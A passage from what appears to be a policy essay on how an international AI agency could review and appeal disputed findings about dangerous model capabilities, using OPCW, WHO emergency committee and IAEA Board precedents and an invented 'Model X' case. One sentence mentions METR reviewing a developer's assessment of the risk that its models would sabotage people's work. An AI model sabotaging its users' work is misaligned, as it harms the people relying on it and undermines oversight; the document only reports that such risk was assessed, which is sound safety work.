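One good laboratory and one crude but different test would therefore do slightly better than three good laboratories that share a method. The IAEA typically sends swipes for both bulk analysis, which measures all the material on the cloth together, and particle analysis, which measures single grains.

For Model X, the agency could add a second harmless task that requires other skills, or ask biologists to watch recordings and judge which of the novices' mistakes the model had prevented. If the two methods gave very different results, the agency should find out why before averaging them, because one method might be measuring something else.

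### The dispute over Douma

The OPCW's best-known scientific dispute began among its own inspectors. On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in an attack on Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. Investigators found two gas cylinders, one on a roof terrace above a hole in the concrete and the other on a bed. In March 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. It did not say who was responsible, but the rebels had no aircraft, so anyone who believed the cylinders were dropped from the air would blame the government.

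Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer who had worked at the sites, compared the damage to the cylinders and the buildings and thought it more likely that someone had placed both cylinders by hand. His assessment leaked in May 2019. In June 2018, a chemist who had worked on the mission's interim report had complained internally that an edited version misrepresented the evidence. He thought the small traces of chlorinated chemicals did not show that the cylinders had released chlorine gas, and he said the editors had removed doubts about whether the victims' symptoms fitted chlorine.

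The inquiry into the two men, mentioned in the section on secret evidence, investigated the leaks. It was not a scientific review and did not try to determine how the cylinders had arrived.

The Director-General answered the scientific criticism in February 2020. He said that Henderson had played only a minor supporting role, that the chemist had left before most of the analysis was done, and that both had reached their conclusions with incomplete information. The mission had since consulted outside engineering experts, and he stood by its report. Henderson disputed this account of his role.

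The later analysis was a proper scientific answer, but Henderson's position in the organization had no bearing on whether his calculations were right. In January 2023 the Investigation and Identification Team, also part of the secretariat, published its own report on Douma. It drew on further expert analysis and found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders. The published evidence now favours the view that the cylinders were dropped from the air. But the team's report came almost four years after the mission's, and in the meantime Russia and Syria had used the leaks to argue that the OPCW suppressed inconvenient views.

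The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors a better way to disagree by letting them attach "differing observations" to the final report of an inspection. The Fact-Finding Mission worked under separate terms of reference, so this rule may not have applied to it, and its Douma report had no dissent attached. If the mission had published Henderson's assessment with its experts' reply, readers could have compared two engineering arguments. Instead they had a leaked paper and an official rebuttal that was partly about who Henderson was.

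An AI agency could let anyone who worked on the evidence attach a short signed statement in their own words, and require the staff to answer it. Outside reviewers should receive the statement before they begin. Governments might misuse this right by pressing their nationals on the staff to object to every unwelcome finding, but readers would probably notice an inspector who dissented only when his own country was involved.

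### American tests of Chinese models

Governments already publish assessments of other countries' AI models, and no international agency reviews those assessments. In May, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of about two months.

CAISI did several things that a reviewer would ask for. It committed to a set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also included tests that are not public, described its settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores.

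The two estimates differ largely because they rest on different tests. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 was never more than 3 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three mathematics competitions. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, it was 34 points behind. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields, and one of them, abstract reasoning, had only one of the nine benchmarks, so that single result counted about as much as the three mathematics competitions together. The July assessment of GLM-5.2 left abstract reasoning out. Either choice is defensible, but it affects the estimated lag in months.

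In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. This does not necessarily contradict CAISI. Leading models all score near 100 percent on an easy test, so a gap of a few points can represent many months of progress.

Critics have also questioned the purpose of the American tests. After CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek models in 2025, Eric Hartford, who develops open models, argued in a blog post that the evaluation had found no malicious code and had presented ordinary weaknesses of open models as a threat from China. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, made this criticism easier by publishing the results with a statement that the Commerce Department would "ensure continued U.S. leadership in AI". Its page on another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, also lists a "CCP alignment score" alongside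 capability scores, where CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party (NIST).

A tester with a stake in the result can still measure correctly, and CAISI's precautions count in its favour. But a Chinese official has good reason to want a Chinese laboratory to repeat the work. The laboratory could repeat the public benchmarks but not PortBench, whose tasks CAISI keeps private. The British institute's part in the Kimi K3 study adds only a little assurance, because two allied governments that run the same tests together probably share most of their errors. An international agency could hold the secret tests and have American and Chinese scientists run them side by side.

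### Reviews that developers commission

Developers sometimes invite outsiders to check their assessments. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained them to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and hacking, and concluded that they still fell short of its "High" threshold. It showed a draft of its assessment to outside reviewers, including METR and SecureBio, two organizations that study dangerous capabilities, and later disclosed which of their recommendations it had and had not adopted. The reviewers checked the analysis and inferences but relied largely on OpenAI's account of its experiments.

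METR also reviewed a 2025 report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument. Reviewers of a capability finding should likewise be free to accept its conclusion and reject some of the reasons for it.

The developer decides whether these reviews happen, who conducts them, and what the reviewers see, and it need not invite a harsh critic again. An international agency could treat such a review as useful evidence, but should not let it replace its own review.

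### The European and UN panels

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) created a scientific panel of up to 60 outside experts, whom the Commission appoints for renewable two-year terms. *Article 90* of the EU's AI Act lets the panel send a "qualified alert" to the Commission's AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

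An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 votes on a full panel. That is a high threshold for a suspicion. The panel covers fields as different as computer science and fundamental rights, so five biologists who saw a danger would have to persuade 26 colleagues, most of whom know little biology. A request for information from a developer needs only a third of the members, and a similar threshold would suit alerts better.

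The AI Office must deal with an alert within two weeks, but the period does not start until the alert is complete, and the Office can ask for more information. If the Office decides not to act, it closes the alert. The regulation does not require the Office to give reasons for closing an alert, although it does require reasons when the Office refuses the panel's request for information. Like the World Health Organization's Emergency Committees, the panel gives its view before the authority decides. It has no power to review the Commission's conclusions afterwards.

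Nationality also limits the choice of experts. Each EU country, plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have between one and three nationals on the panel if enough qualified people apply. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries. A full panel can therefore have at most 12 members from other countries, including the United States and China, where most leading developers are. Quotas can make a panel more acceptable to governments, but they may exclude the best specialist on a particular question.

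In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly set up a panel with a much broader subject, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They write an annual summary of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, excluding military uses. The summary must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The panel has no role in individual cases, so it could not decide whether Model X is dangerous, but it could report whether scientists agree that success at harmless laboratory tasks predicts success at dangerous ones. An agency could then cite that report instead of relying only on its own biologists.

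### Who picks the reviewers

Many of the people best at eliciting a model's abilities work for developers, used to work for them, or hope to. A panel that excluded everyone with such ties might be unable to tell a good test from a bad one. But including them creates conflicts of interest, because a developer's employee may go easy on the company's model, while a rival's employee would gain if the agency restricted it.

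The EU's conflict-of-interest rules cover ties to any developer. Panel members may not work for a developer during their term or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the European Commission publishes their declarations of interest. When the Commission hires outsiders to test a model, it must also consider their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. It must take into account any earlier work for the Commission too, which is sensible because a reviewer who depends on the agency for future contracts may hesitate to contradict it. Such a tie does not automatically disqualify anyone.

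The shortage is mainly of people who know how to get the most out of a model, and only the question of elicitation requires them. The rest of the work of judging Model X requires laboratory biologists and statisticians, few of whom depend on AI companies. Developers' employees could explain technical points to the reviewers without joining in their conclusions. In the longer run, the agency could pay for and train its own elicitation specialists. The nuclear laboratories' two to five years of preparation suggest that the agency should start well before the first disputed case.

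Neither the staff nor the assessed party should choose the reviewers alone. The agency could keep a standing list of people who have passed its proficiency tests and draw names from it by lot within each field. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can reject an inspector in advance, but it cannot have anyone removed from an inspection team once it has received notice of the inspection. If rejections leave too few inspectors, the Director-General refers the matter to the Executive Council. An AI agency could likewise require parties to object to reviewers before the draw, with an exception for conflicts of interest that come to light only afterward.

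In the invented Model X case, the agency draws a statistician, a laboratory biologist and an elicitation specialist. The specialist has disclosed that she left a rival company 18 months ago, which satisfies the agency's 12-month limit. The reviewers find that seven of the nine novices who used the checklist succeeded. Of the other 51 novices with Model X, 20 succeeded, or 39%, compared with 28% of the group without the model. Excluding the checklist users therefore reduces the gain from 17 percentage points to 11.

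The statistician warns that 11 may be too low because the nine novices who opened the checklist chose to do so. They may have been more careful than the others and would have done well anyway. The biologist thinks the checklist could have prevented at least two failures, and the elicitation specialist finds no fault with how the engineers prepared the model. All three agree that they cannot separate the effect of the checklist from that of Model X using the existing data, and they recommend a new trial in which both groups receive the checklist. Meanwhile, the staff must decide how much the reviewers' answer should lower their probability of 55%.

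## Expert committees that advise before the decision: the World Health Organization

The three reviewers in the invented Model X case could not separate the checklist's effect from the model's. A new trial would take two months, and somebody has to decide what the agency will state in the meantime. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, faces a similar problem when a new disease spreads. Its Director-General decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern", usually after outside experts give advice.

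### How WHO declares an emergency

The International Health Regulations define such an emergency as an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. "Extraordinary" is as vague as "substantial help". Articles 12, 48 and 49 set out the procedure:

1. The Director-General consults the state where the outbreak is occurring. They have 48 hours to agree on whether it is an emergency.
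2. The Director-General picks an Emergency Committee from a standing roster of experts, according to their expertise and with regard to geographical balance. The members should include at least one expert whom the affected state has nominated.
3. The Director-General sends the committee an agenda, the evidence and any recommendations he proposes to issue.
4. The affected state presents its views, but it cannot have the meeting postponed in order to prepare them.
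5. The committee gives its advice and writes a brief summary report.
6. The Director-General makes the final decision, sends it to all states with the committee's views, and then informs the public.

A declaration lets the Director-General issue temporary recommendations, which expire after three months unless he extends them. Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) notes that these recommendations do not legally bind states. A capability finding that stopped a training run would have harsher consequences, so it would need a procedure at least as good as the WHO's.

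The older text of Article 49 required the Director-General to send states the committee's views, according to a summary by PAHO (2023), WHO's regional office for the Americas. Amendments in force for most states since September 2025 also require him to send the committee's composition and the evidence that supports any temporary recommendations. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) marks the new wording. Article 49 still does not require him to publish a vote or give reasons for rejecting the committee's advice.

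It does not mention dissent either. The same Regulations let members of a different body, the Review Committee, attach a dissenting report with reasons. The amendments place the Emergency Committee under WHO's general rules for expert panels, so its members may now be able to claim a similar right.

A larger gap is that the committee gives its views only when the Director-General asks for them. If he sees no emergency, he need not convene anyone. The procedure can therefore catch a false alarm more easily than a missed danger. An AI agency could let a third of the experts on its roster demand a meeting, so that a committee could also review findings that clear a model.

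### The secret committee of 2009

The first Emergency Committee met on 25 April 2009, as a new H1N1 influenza virus spread from North America. According to WHO, it met again on 27 April, 5 June and 11 June, the day Director-General Margaret Chan announced a pandemic. WHO named the chair but kept the other members' names secret to protect them from outside pressure. They might well have faced such pressure, because the announcement activated contracts under which several governments had agreed to buy vaccines.

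In June 2010 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that scientists who had helped write WHO's earlier guidance on pandemics had taken money from makers of flu drugs. Outsiders could not tell whether the Emergency Committee had similar conflicts of interest, because WHO kept its members' names secret. A committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly criticized this secrecy, also in June. WHO published the names in August 2010, once the pandemic was over, and several members turned out to have declared ties to industry.

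A review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, reported in 2011. It found no evidence of wrongdoing and no direct evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions. It thought secrecy was understandable for a committee that met once but inappropriate for one that served for many months, and it recommended that WHO disclose committee members' identities and interests.

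This conclusion is somewhat reassuring, but the Director-General also appoints the members of review committees, and finding no evidence of influence two years later does not rule it out. If WHO had published the names and interests in April 2009, critics could have objected while there was still time to replace a member.

### An even split over COVID-19

The committee on the new coronavirus met on 22 January 2020 and again the next day, when China had confirmed 557 cases. WHO (2020) reported "divergent views" at the two meetings and no recommendation to declare an emergency. Down To Earth's *'Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet'* (2020) quotes the chair, Didier Houssin, as telling reporters that half the members wanted a declaration.

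The official statement shows that the members disagreed and explains why several thought a declaration premature. It omits that they were evenly divided, and it gives none of the arguments for a declaration.

The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare an emergency. The committee met again on 30 January, as WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2020) records, and this time advised a declaration, which he made that day. An independent panel that later reviewed the COVID-19 response concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. It also found that many governments did little during February, even after the declaration, so the week's delay in declaring an emergency may have mattered less than their inaction that month.

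Several members had objected to only two options, and the committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. But when states amended the Regulations in 2024, they rejected a proposal for an early alert and added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". An AI agency can partly avoid this problem by asking its experts for a probability, so that someone who thinks there is a 45% chance of danger does not have to choose between "emergency" and "no emergency".

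### Mpox and a majority against

In June 2022 a committee on mpox, then called monkeypox, agreed that the outbreak was not an international emergency, although some members had doubts. Countries had reported 3,040 cases by then, according to Tedros's statement of 23 July (WHO, 2022). By 20 July they had reported 14,533 cases and five deaths, and Tedros asked the committee again whether the outbreak was an international emergency.

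The second meeting lasted seven hours and ended without consensus. The members split 9–6 against a declaration, according to The European Conservative's *WHO Declares Monkeypox a Public Health Emergency*. The total matches the 15 members listed as attending in the committee's report. Tedros declared an emergency two days later.

His statement covered the factors that Article 12 required him to consider. The virus had spread quickly to many countries that had not seen it before, and the outbreak met the legal definition of an emergency. The committee had not reached a consensus, many scientific questions remained open, and WHO rated the risk as moderate worldwide and high in Europe. He summed up by saying that the virus was spreading in new ways "about which we understand too little".

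This was a much fuller explanation than WHO had given in January 2020. The committee's report, published by WHO (2022), was also fuller. It listed the arguments for and against separately, but did not attribute them to individual members or give the vote. Supporters of a declaration pointed to rising case numbers, infections in children and pregnant women, and the risk that the disease would become permanently established. Opponents answered that WHO's risk assessment had not changed since June, that most patients were not severely ill, and that cases in some countries were levelling off.

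Many of the arguments were about the effects of a declaration. Supporters thought it would bring money and political attention. Opponents feared that it would increase stigma against gay and bisexual men, who accounted for most cases, and create unnecessary demand for scarce vaccines. These concerns are reasonable but don't help establish whether the outbreak was "extraordinary". Tedros warned against stigma in his statement but didn't explain why he rejected the view that a declaration would make it worse.

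The outbreak began to decline within weeks. The declaration may have helped, or targeted measures may already have been working, as opponents argued.

An AI agency should avoid mixing questions in this way. A biologist on the Model X committee might vote against a finding because the evidence is weak or because the finding would damage a useful company, and the vote count would not show which. The agency should ask the experts only whether the evidence meets the standard of proof, and let the council decide what to do about the answer.

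### An Ebola declaration before any advice

On 17 May 2026 Tedros declared an emergency over an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda without waiting for a committee, because he thought the situation was too urgent. WHO (2026) quotes him as saying that no Director-General had done this before. He had consulted both countries' health ministers.

Article 12 appears to allow this when the affected states agree. The Director-General then needs the committee's views on the recommendations. If a state disagrees, the committee procedure must be used to decide whether there is an emergency. But Article 12 also lists the committee's advice among the things he must consider when deciding, so the text is not entirely clear.

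WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives reasons for each part of the definition. Laboratories had found the virus in eight of the first 13 samples, which suggested the outbreak was much larger than the eight confirmed cases in the Congolese province of Ituri. Two travellers from the Congo had tested positive in Uganda's capital, so the disease had already crossed a border. No vaccine or treatment had been approved for this species of the virus.

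The first version of the statement also reported a confirmed case in Kinshasa, the Congolese capital. A further test was negative, and WHO corrected the statement the same day, with a note quoting the old and new wording. The mistake did not affect the conclusion because the evidence of international spread came from Uganda. WHO's statement shows that an agency can publish its reasons even when it acts in a hurry, and correct them openly.

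The committee met two days after the declaration. According to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), the committee's advice "aligned" with the Director-General's decision. Experts who are asked about a decision that is already public know that disagreeing will embarrass the person who appointed them, though the evidence here was strong and the members may well have reached the same view on their own. Later meetings are easier to treat as independent because there are new facts to discuss. The committee has continued to meet, and WHO (2026) updated its recommendations in late November after one of those meetings.

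An AI agency could copy the WHO's order of events for a short interim measure, with a committee meeting within days. It should be more careful about letting the assessed state's agreement replace expert advice, because the state may bargain away its developer's objections.

### When advice constrains and when it shields

The mpox decision was the first declaration without the committee's endorsement since states created the system in 2005, according to EATG's *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency* (2022). Until then the committee had close to a veto in practice, although its advice was never binding. A director-general who contradicts a panel of specialists can expect questions from governments and journalists, and will be blamed alone if the decision turns out badly.

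The same fear can make advice a way to avoid blame. In January 2020 Tedros could point to a committee that had not recommended a declaration, while its members could point out that the decision was his. A director-general can make blame easier to avoid by choosing cautious experts or by asking a convenient question, such as whether more evidence is desirable, to which experts will nearly always say yes.

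Requiring the director-general to explain only departures from the committee's advice would make this worse, because agreeing would require no explanation. The director-general should have to give reasons whether or not they follow the advice, and publish the exact question put to the experts. An agency could also choose most of the committee's members by lot from its roster, as with the reviewers in the previous section.

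The committee's voting rule also matters. Article 49 does not set one, and WHO reports whether members reached a consensus. Prater (2022), in *Monkeypox outbreak a global public health emergency, World Health Organization director-general declares*, wrote that the mpox committee had twice failed to reach a consensus, but in June it had agreed against a declaration. Declaring an emergency then would have contradicted the committee, whereas after the later 9–6 split against declaring, WHO could say that there was no agreed advice to contradict. Under majority rule, those nine votes would have been advice not to declare.

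Making the majority's advice binding would prevent a director-general from ignoring it. But it would also have stopped the mpox declaration, and it would leave the final decision to part-time experts whom states cannot easily hold to account. A compromise is to let the committee overrule the director-general only by a large majority, such as two-thirds.

Publishing members' names reveals conflicts of interest, as the 2009 case showed, but it also opens members to pressure. An expert may hesitate to vote against her country's leading AI company if she will need a research grant from its government next year. An agency can reduce this pressure by publishing every member's name and interests, the vote count and the arguments, but not how each member voted. However, a member with a weak argument then never has to defend it in public.

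### A 7–5 split on Model X

In the invented case, the staff now think the checklist produced one of the 27 successes with Model X. That leaves the probability of substantial help at 50.3%, just above the 50% standard of proof. The director-general asks a committee of twelve whether the evidence meets the standard. Seven members say no and five say yes, but the director-general still wants to keep the finding.

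| Design | Is the director-general free to maintain it? | What the director-general must publish |
|---|---|---|
| A majority binds | No | The committee's decision and its reasons |
| Only two-thirds bind | Yes, because eight votes against were needed | The vote, to show that it fell short |
| Advisory, with secret names and votes | Yes | That the committee met and expressed a range of views |
| Advisory, with names, votes and minority views | Yes | The members and their interests, the 7–5 vote, and both sides' arguments |
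| The same, with a duty to explain | Yes | All of that, and an answer to the majority's main argument |

Under the secret design, the director-general could maintain the finding in two sentences, and readers could not tell a 7–5 split from an 11–1 defeat. With a duty to explain, the statement might read:

> Seven of the twelve experts advised me that the evidence does not meet our standard, because the checklist probably produced at least two of the successes. The other five thought it had made no difference. I maintain the finding. I believe the checklist produced one success, which leaves the probability at 50.3%. The majority relied on the outside biologist who reviewed the trial, while I rely on our own engineers, who wrote the checklist.

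Few directors-general would want to sign the last sentence, so having to write it might persuade this one to withdraw the finding until the new trial is complete.

The vote alone is weak evidence. Suppose that each expert independently gets such questions right 60% of the time, and that before the vote a yes and a no were equally likely to be correct. The odds that a 7–5 majority is right are then

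(0.6 / 0.4)⁷⁻⁵ = 2.25 to 1,

or about 69%. Two experts who agreed with each other would be just as convincing, because only the margin counts. The true figure is probably lower, since all twelve read the same file and may share its errors.

Readers would learn more from probabilities than from votes. Suppose two members would leave out everyone who used the checklist, which gives a 38% chance of substantial help. Five think the checklist produced two successes, which gives 46%, and the other five accept the corrected score, which gives 55%. These experts disagree about a detail, and their average is about 48%. If seven members had said 10% and five had said 90%, the vote would also have been 7–5, but the agency would have needed to investigate a fundamental disagreement.

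The director-general could also use these figures to differ from the majority in a better way, by accepting that the finding is unproved, publishing the range of 38% to 55%, and asking the council to restrict Model X for the two months that the new trial will take. Even 38% is far above the 9% threshold that applies when a missed danger is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The director-general would then be disagreeing with the majority about how much risk to accept, on which scientists have no special authority.

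Suppose the developer's government nominated one of the seven. Without that expert's vote, the result is 6–5. The government has already had its chance to reply, so the agency could let the nominee explain technical points but not vote. Otherwise the majority will look partisan to anyone who fears the model. And if the director-general maintains the finding despite the majority, the government can tell the political council that most of the agency's own experts sided with the government.

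## Appeal to a political council

In the invented Model X case, the director-general has maintained the finding at 50.3%, although seven of the twelve outside experts thought the evidence fell short. The developer's government now appeals to the agency's political council. What the council can do depends on the role that the treaty gives it:

| Role of the council | If the council does nothing | Existing example |
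|---|---|---|
| It must confirm the finding | The finding has no legal effect | The IAEA Board, when it decides whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement |
| It may overturn the finding | The finding takes effect | EU finance ministers, when the European Commission proposes to fine a euro country |
| It decides only the consequences | The finding stands, but nothing follows from it | The OPCW Council, after staff identified who had used chemical weapons in Syria |

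### The default rule

The default rule determines whether a finding stands if the council does not act. It matters because governments often prefer not to act. A government may abstain because it is unsure of the evidence or wants to stay on good terms with both the accuser and the accused.

Suppose that a council of 35 states needs two-thirds of all its members, or 24 votes, to pass any motion. If the council must confirm a finding, any 12 members can defeat it by abstaining or staying away. If the council can only overturn a finding, any 12 members can save it in the same way. In general, a motion that needs k votes out of N fails once

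N − k + 1

members decline to vote for it. The arithmetic is identical under both rules, but a duty to confirm obliges the supporters of the finding to collect 24 votes, while a power to overturn obliges the assessed state to collect them.

How a council counts abstentions also affects who has power. Some councils count only the votes for and against, so an abstention has no effect. Others require a share of all members to vote in favor, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

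A default can also favour one kind of error. If the council must confirm a finding that a model is dangerous, but a clearance takes effect at once, inaction by the council will always favour release. Drafters who fear missed dangers more than false alarms could let findings of danger stand unless the council overturns them, and allow a quarter of the members to send a clearance back to the staff.

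### How the IAEA Board reported Iran

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute requires inspectors to report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board then calls on the state to remedy any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and must report it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The inspectors' conclusion therefore has no formal consequence until the Board adopts it.

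Paragraph 19 of the standard safeguards agreement lets the Board report a state when the agency cannot rule out that nuclear material has gone to weapons, even without proof of such a diversion. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, explains that the negotiators thought the agency was unlikely ever to prove diversion. But before reporting a state, the Board must give it "every reasonable opportunity" to provide reassurance.

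The Board received the Director General's comprehensive report on Iran at the end of May 2025 and on 12 June voted on a resolution drafted by the United States, Britain, France and Germany. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reports 19 votes in favour, three against (China, Russia and Burkina Faso) and 11 abstentions. Paraguay and Venezuela could not vote.

In its resolution (IAEA, 2025), the Board found that Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material was non-compliance. It also found that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted, and that this raised questions for the Security Council. But the Board did not yet report Iran to the Council, saying it would address the "timing and content" of the report later. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined.

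The Board passed two more resolutions before it reported Iran to the Security Council. The first, in November 2025, told Iran to account for its uranium and cooperate with inspectors. Iran responded by formally ending an agreement on how inspections would resume (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). The second, in June 2026, repeated the Board's finding and again put off the report (IAEA, 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*). The Board reported Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

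The Board had gone through the same two stages twenty years earlier. The older figures come from the IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005 and 2006).

| Date | Decision on Iran | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Finds non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 February 2006 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 June 2025 | Finds non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
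| 20 November 2025 | Demands information and cooperation | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Repeats the finding | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The finding came 12 days after the Director General's report, but the referral took another 454 days. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four sponsors told the Board that reporting was a "mandatory obligation" and that the Board had deferred it at successive meetings to give Iran time. Although they did not dwell on it, their own resolution of June 2025 had left the date for reporting open.

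Whether the Board may wait so long is a matter of interpretation. Carlson reads the Statute as requiring the Board to report non-compliance once it has found it. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, points out in the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible* that the Statute sets no deadline for the report. He adds that in every earlier case except Iran's the Board had reported within days. Both can be right, since the Board can be required to report without having a deadline. A treaty on AI could avoid the problem by giving the council a fixed time to report, such as 30 days.

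### Iran's objections

In *Iran* (Najafi, 2025), a statement to the Board on the day of the first vote, Iran's ambassador called the resolution politically motivated and "legally flawed". He argued that the agency's report contained no evidence of non-compliance or of diversion to weapons. The argument about diversion is irrelevant, because paragraph 19 requires only that the agency be unable to rule it out. The Board had also based its finding of non-compliance on Iran's failure to cooperate, which the report described at length.

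By September 2026 Iran had a better argument. Najafi said that American and Israeli air strikes had made safe access to the nuclear sites "materially impossible", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*. A deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, complained that the attackers had disrupted inspections and then used the disruption as a pretext. This is a serious answer to the complaint about the bombed sites, especially as one of the resolution's sponsors had done some of the bombing. But it doesn't address the original finding, which was about Iran's conduct between 2019 and the first attack.

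Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, also denied that the resolution reflected an international consensus. He noted in an interview, summarized in bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), that about a third of the Board had opposed it or withheld support. His figure is correct, since 12 of the 35 members did not vote for it. Eight abstained, one could not vote because it had not paid its contributions, and only three were willing to oppose the report openly by voting against the resolution.

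### The September vote under other rules

The Board takes most decisions by a majority of the members who vote for or against. Under IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, a member who abstains counts as not voting, and a tied motion fails. The same 23 votes would not have been enough under some other rules:

| Rule | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes for and against (the Board's rule) | 14 of 26 | Passes |
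| Majority of all members | 18 of 35 | Passes |
| Two-thirds of votes for and against | 18 of 26 | Passes |
| Two-thirds of members entitled to vote | 23 of 34 | Passes exactly |
| Two-thirds of all members | 24 of 35 | Fails by one vote |
| Three-quarters of all members | 27 of 35 | Fails by four votes |
| Any single member may veto | No votes against | Fails |

The two-thirds rules that count members differ only in whether they include one country that hasn't paid its contributions. The resolution fails if that country still counts as a member and passes if it doesn't. Drafters of a treaty might easily leave this vague, and a dispute over a finding would be a bad time to settle it.

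The original finding of June 2025 had less support. Its 19 votes were one more than a majority of all members would have required, and five short of two-thirds. The 27 votes of February 2006, which included those of Russia and China, would have satisfied every rule in the table except the veto.

If the Director General could have reported Iran to the Security Council unless a majority of all members objected, Iran would have needed 18 votes to block the report and could count on three. It might have won over some of the countries that abstained in 2026, because governments choose their votes with the rule in mind, and those countries could be fairly sure that the resolution would pass without them. These recounts show how sensitive the result is to the rule, but not how the same governments would have voted under another one.

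A veto could still block any action that follows from the report. Russia and China are permanent members of the Security Council, so Murphy considers concrete action there unlikely. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, a single council member could block the agency itself.

### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state request a challenge inspection anywhere on another state's territory, and makes it very hard for governments to stop one. The Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* allows the Executive Council to stop the inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the Convention's scope. Three-quarters of all Council members must vote to stop it within 12 hours of the Council receiving the request. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may take part in the decision.

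The Council has 41 members, so a motion to stop an inspection needs 31 votes. If the two states in the dispute both sit on the Council and still count towards its total, 31 of the other 39 must agree. Nine governments could keep the inspection going by not voting.

The Council has more power after the inspection. It reviews the inspectors' final report and considers whether there was a violation and whether the requesting state abused its right. Both states may take part in this review. If the Council finds abuse, it can consider making the requesting state pay some of the cost. The Convention thus discourages malicious requests without requiring honest states to seek permission first.

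An AI agency could use the same approach for testing. If a developer's government had to persuade three-quarters of the council within 12 hours to block an evaluation, it could rarely delay one long enough for the developer to alter the model. But a three-quarters rule is harder to justify for a restriction that lasts for years, because an unnecessary ban does much more damage than an unnecessary inspection.

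### From findings on Syria to a suspension

In April 2020, the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team published conclusions that blamed Syria's air force for the attacks at Ltamenah. The team did not need any council to approve its conclusions, but the Executive Council then had to decide what to do about them.

The Council voted 29 to 3 for the motion on 9 July, with 9 abstentions. That was one vote more than the 28 required, since decisions of substance need two-thirds of all 41 members. The Council set the 90-day deadline that Syria missed and also ordered inspections twice a year at the airbases the team had identified, according to The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

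The Conference, in which every member state has a vote, had to decide the next step. Article XII of the Convention lets the Conference suspend a state's rights if the state fails to carry out the Council's requests in time. In April 2021 it suspended Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions (Oman Observer). Syria voted against the suspension, the first the organization had imposed on a member (Newsday).

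The Conference counts only votes for and against, so the suspension passed with 85% of the vote (87 of 102). But the OPCW had 193 member states, and fewer than half of them voted for the suspension. It would have failed under a rule requiring a majority of all members. Large assemblies need to be careful with such rules, because many small countries do not attend every vote.

The penalty came 378 days after the team's report. Governments spent most of that time giving Syria a chance to comply and waiting for the next meeting of the Conference. A delay that long would make a council almost useless against a dangerous AI model unless an interim measure was already in force.

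Governments later relaxed the condition for ending the penalty. Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights only after the Director-General reported that it had completed every measure. In November 2025, after a new Syrian government began to cooperate, the Conference let the Council decide for itself whether to restore them, in light of "any progress made". OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) adds that this sets no precedent. The Council restored the rights by consensus in July 2026. Ten days earlier, 19 of the 26 issues the secretariat had raised were still unresolved, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*.

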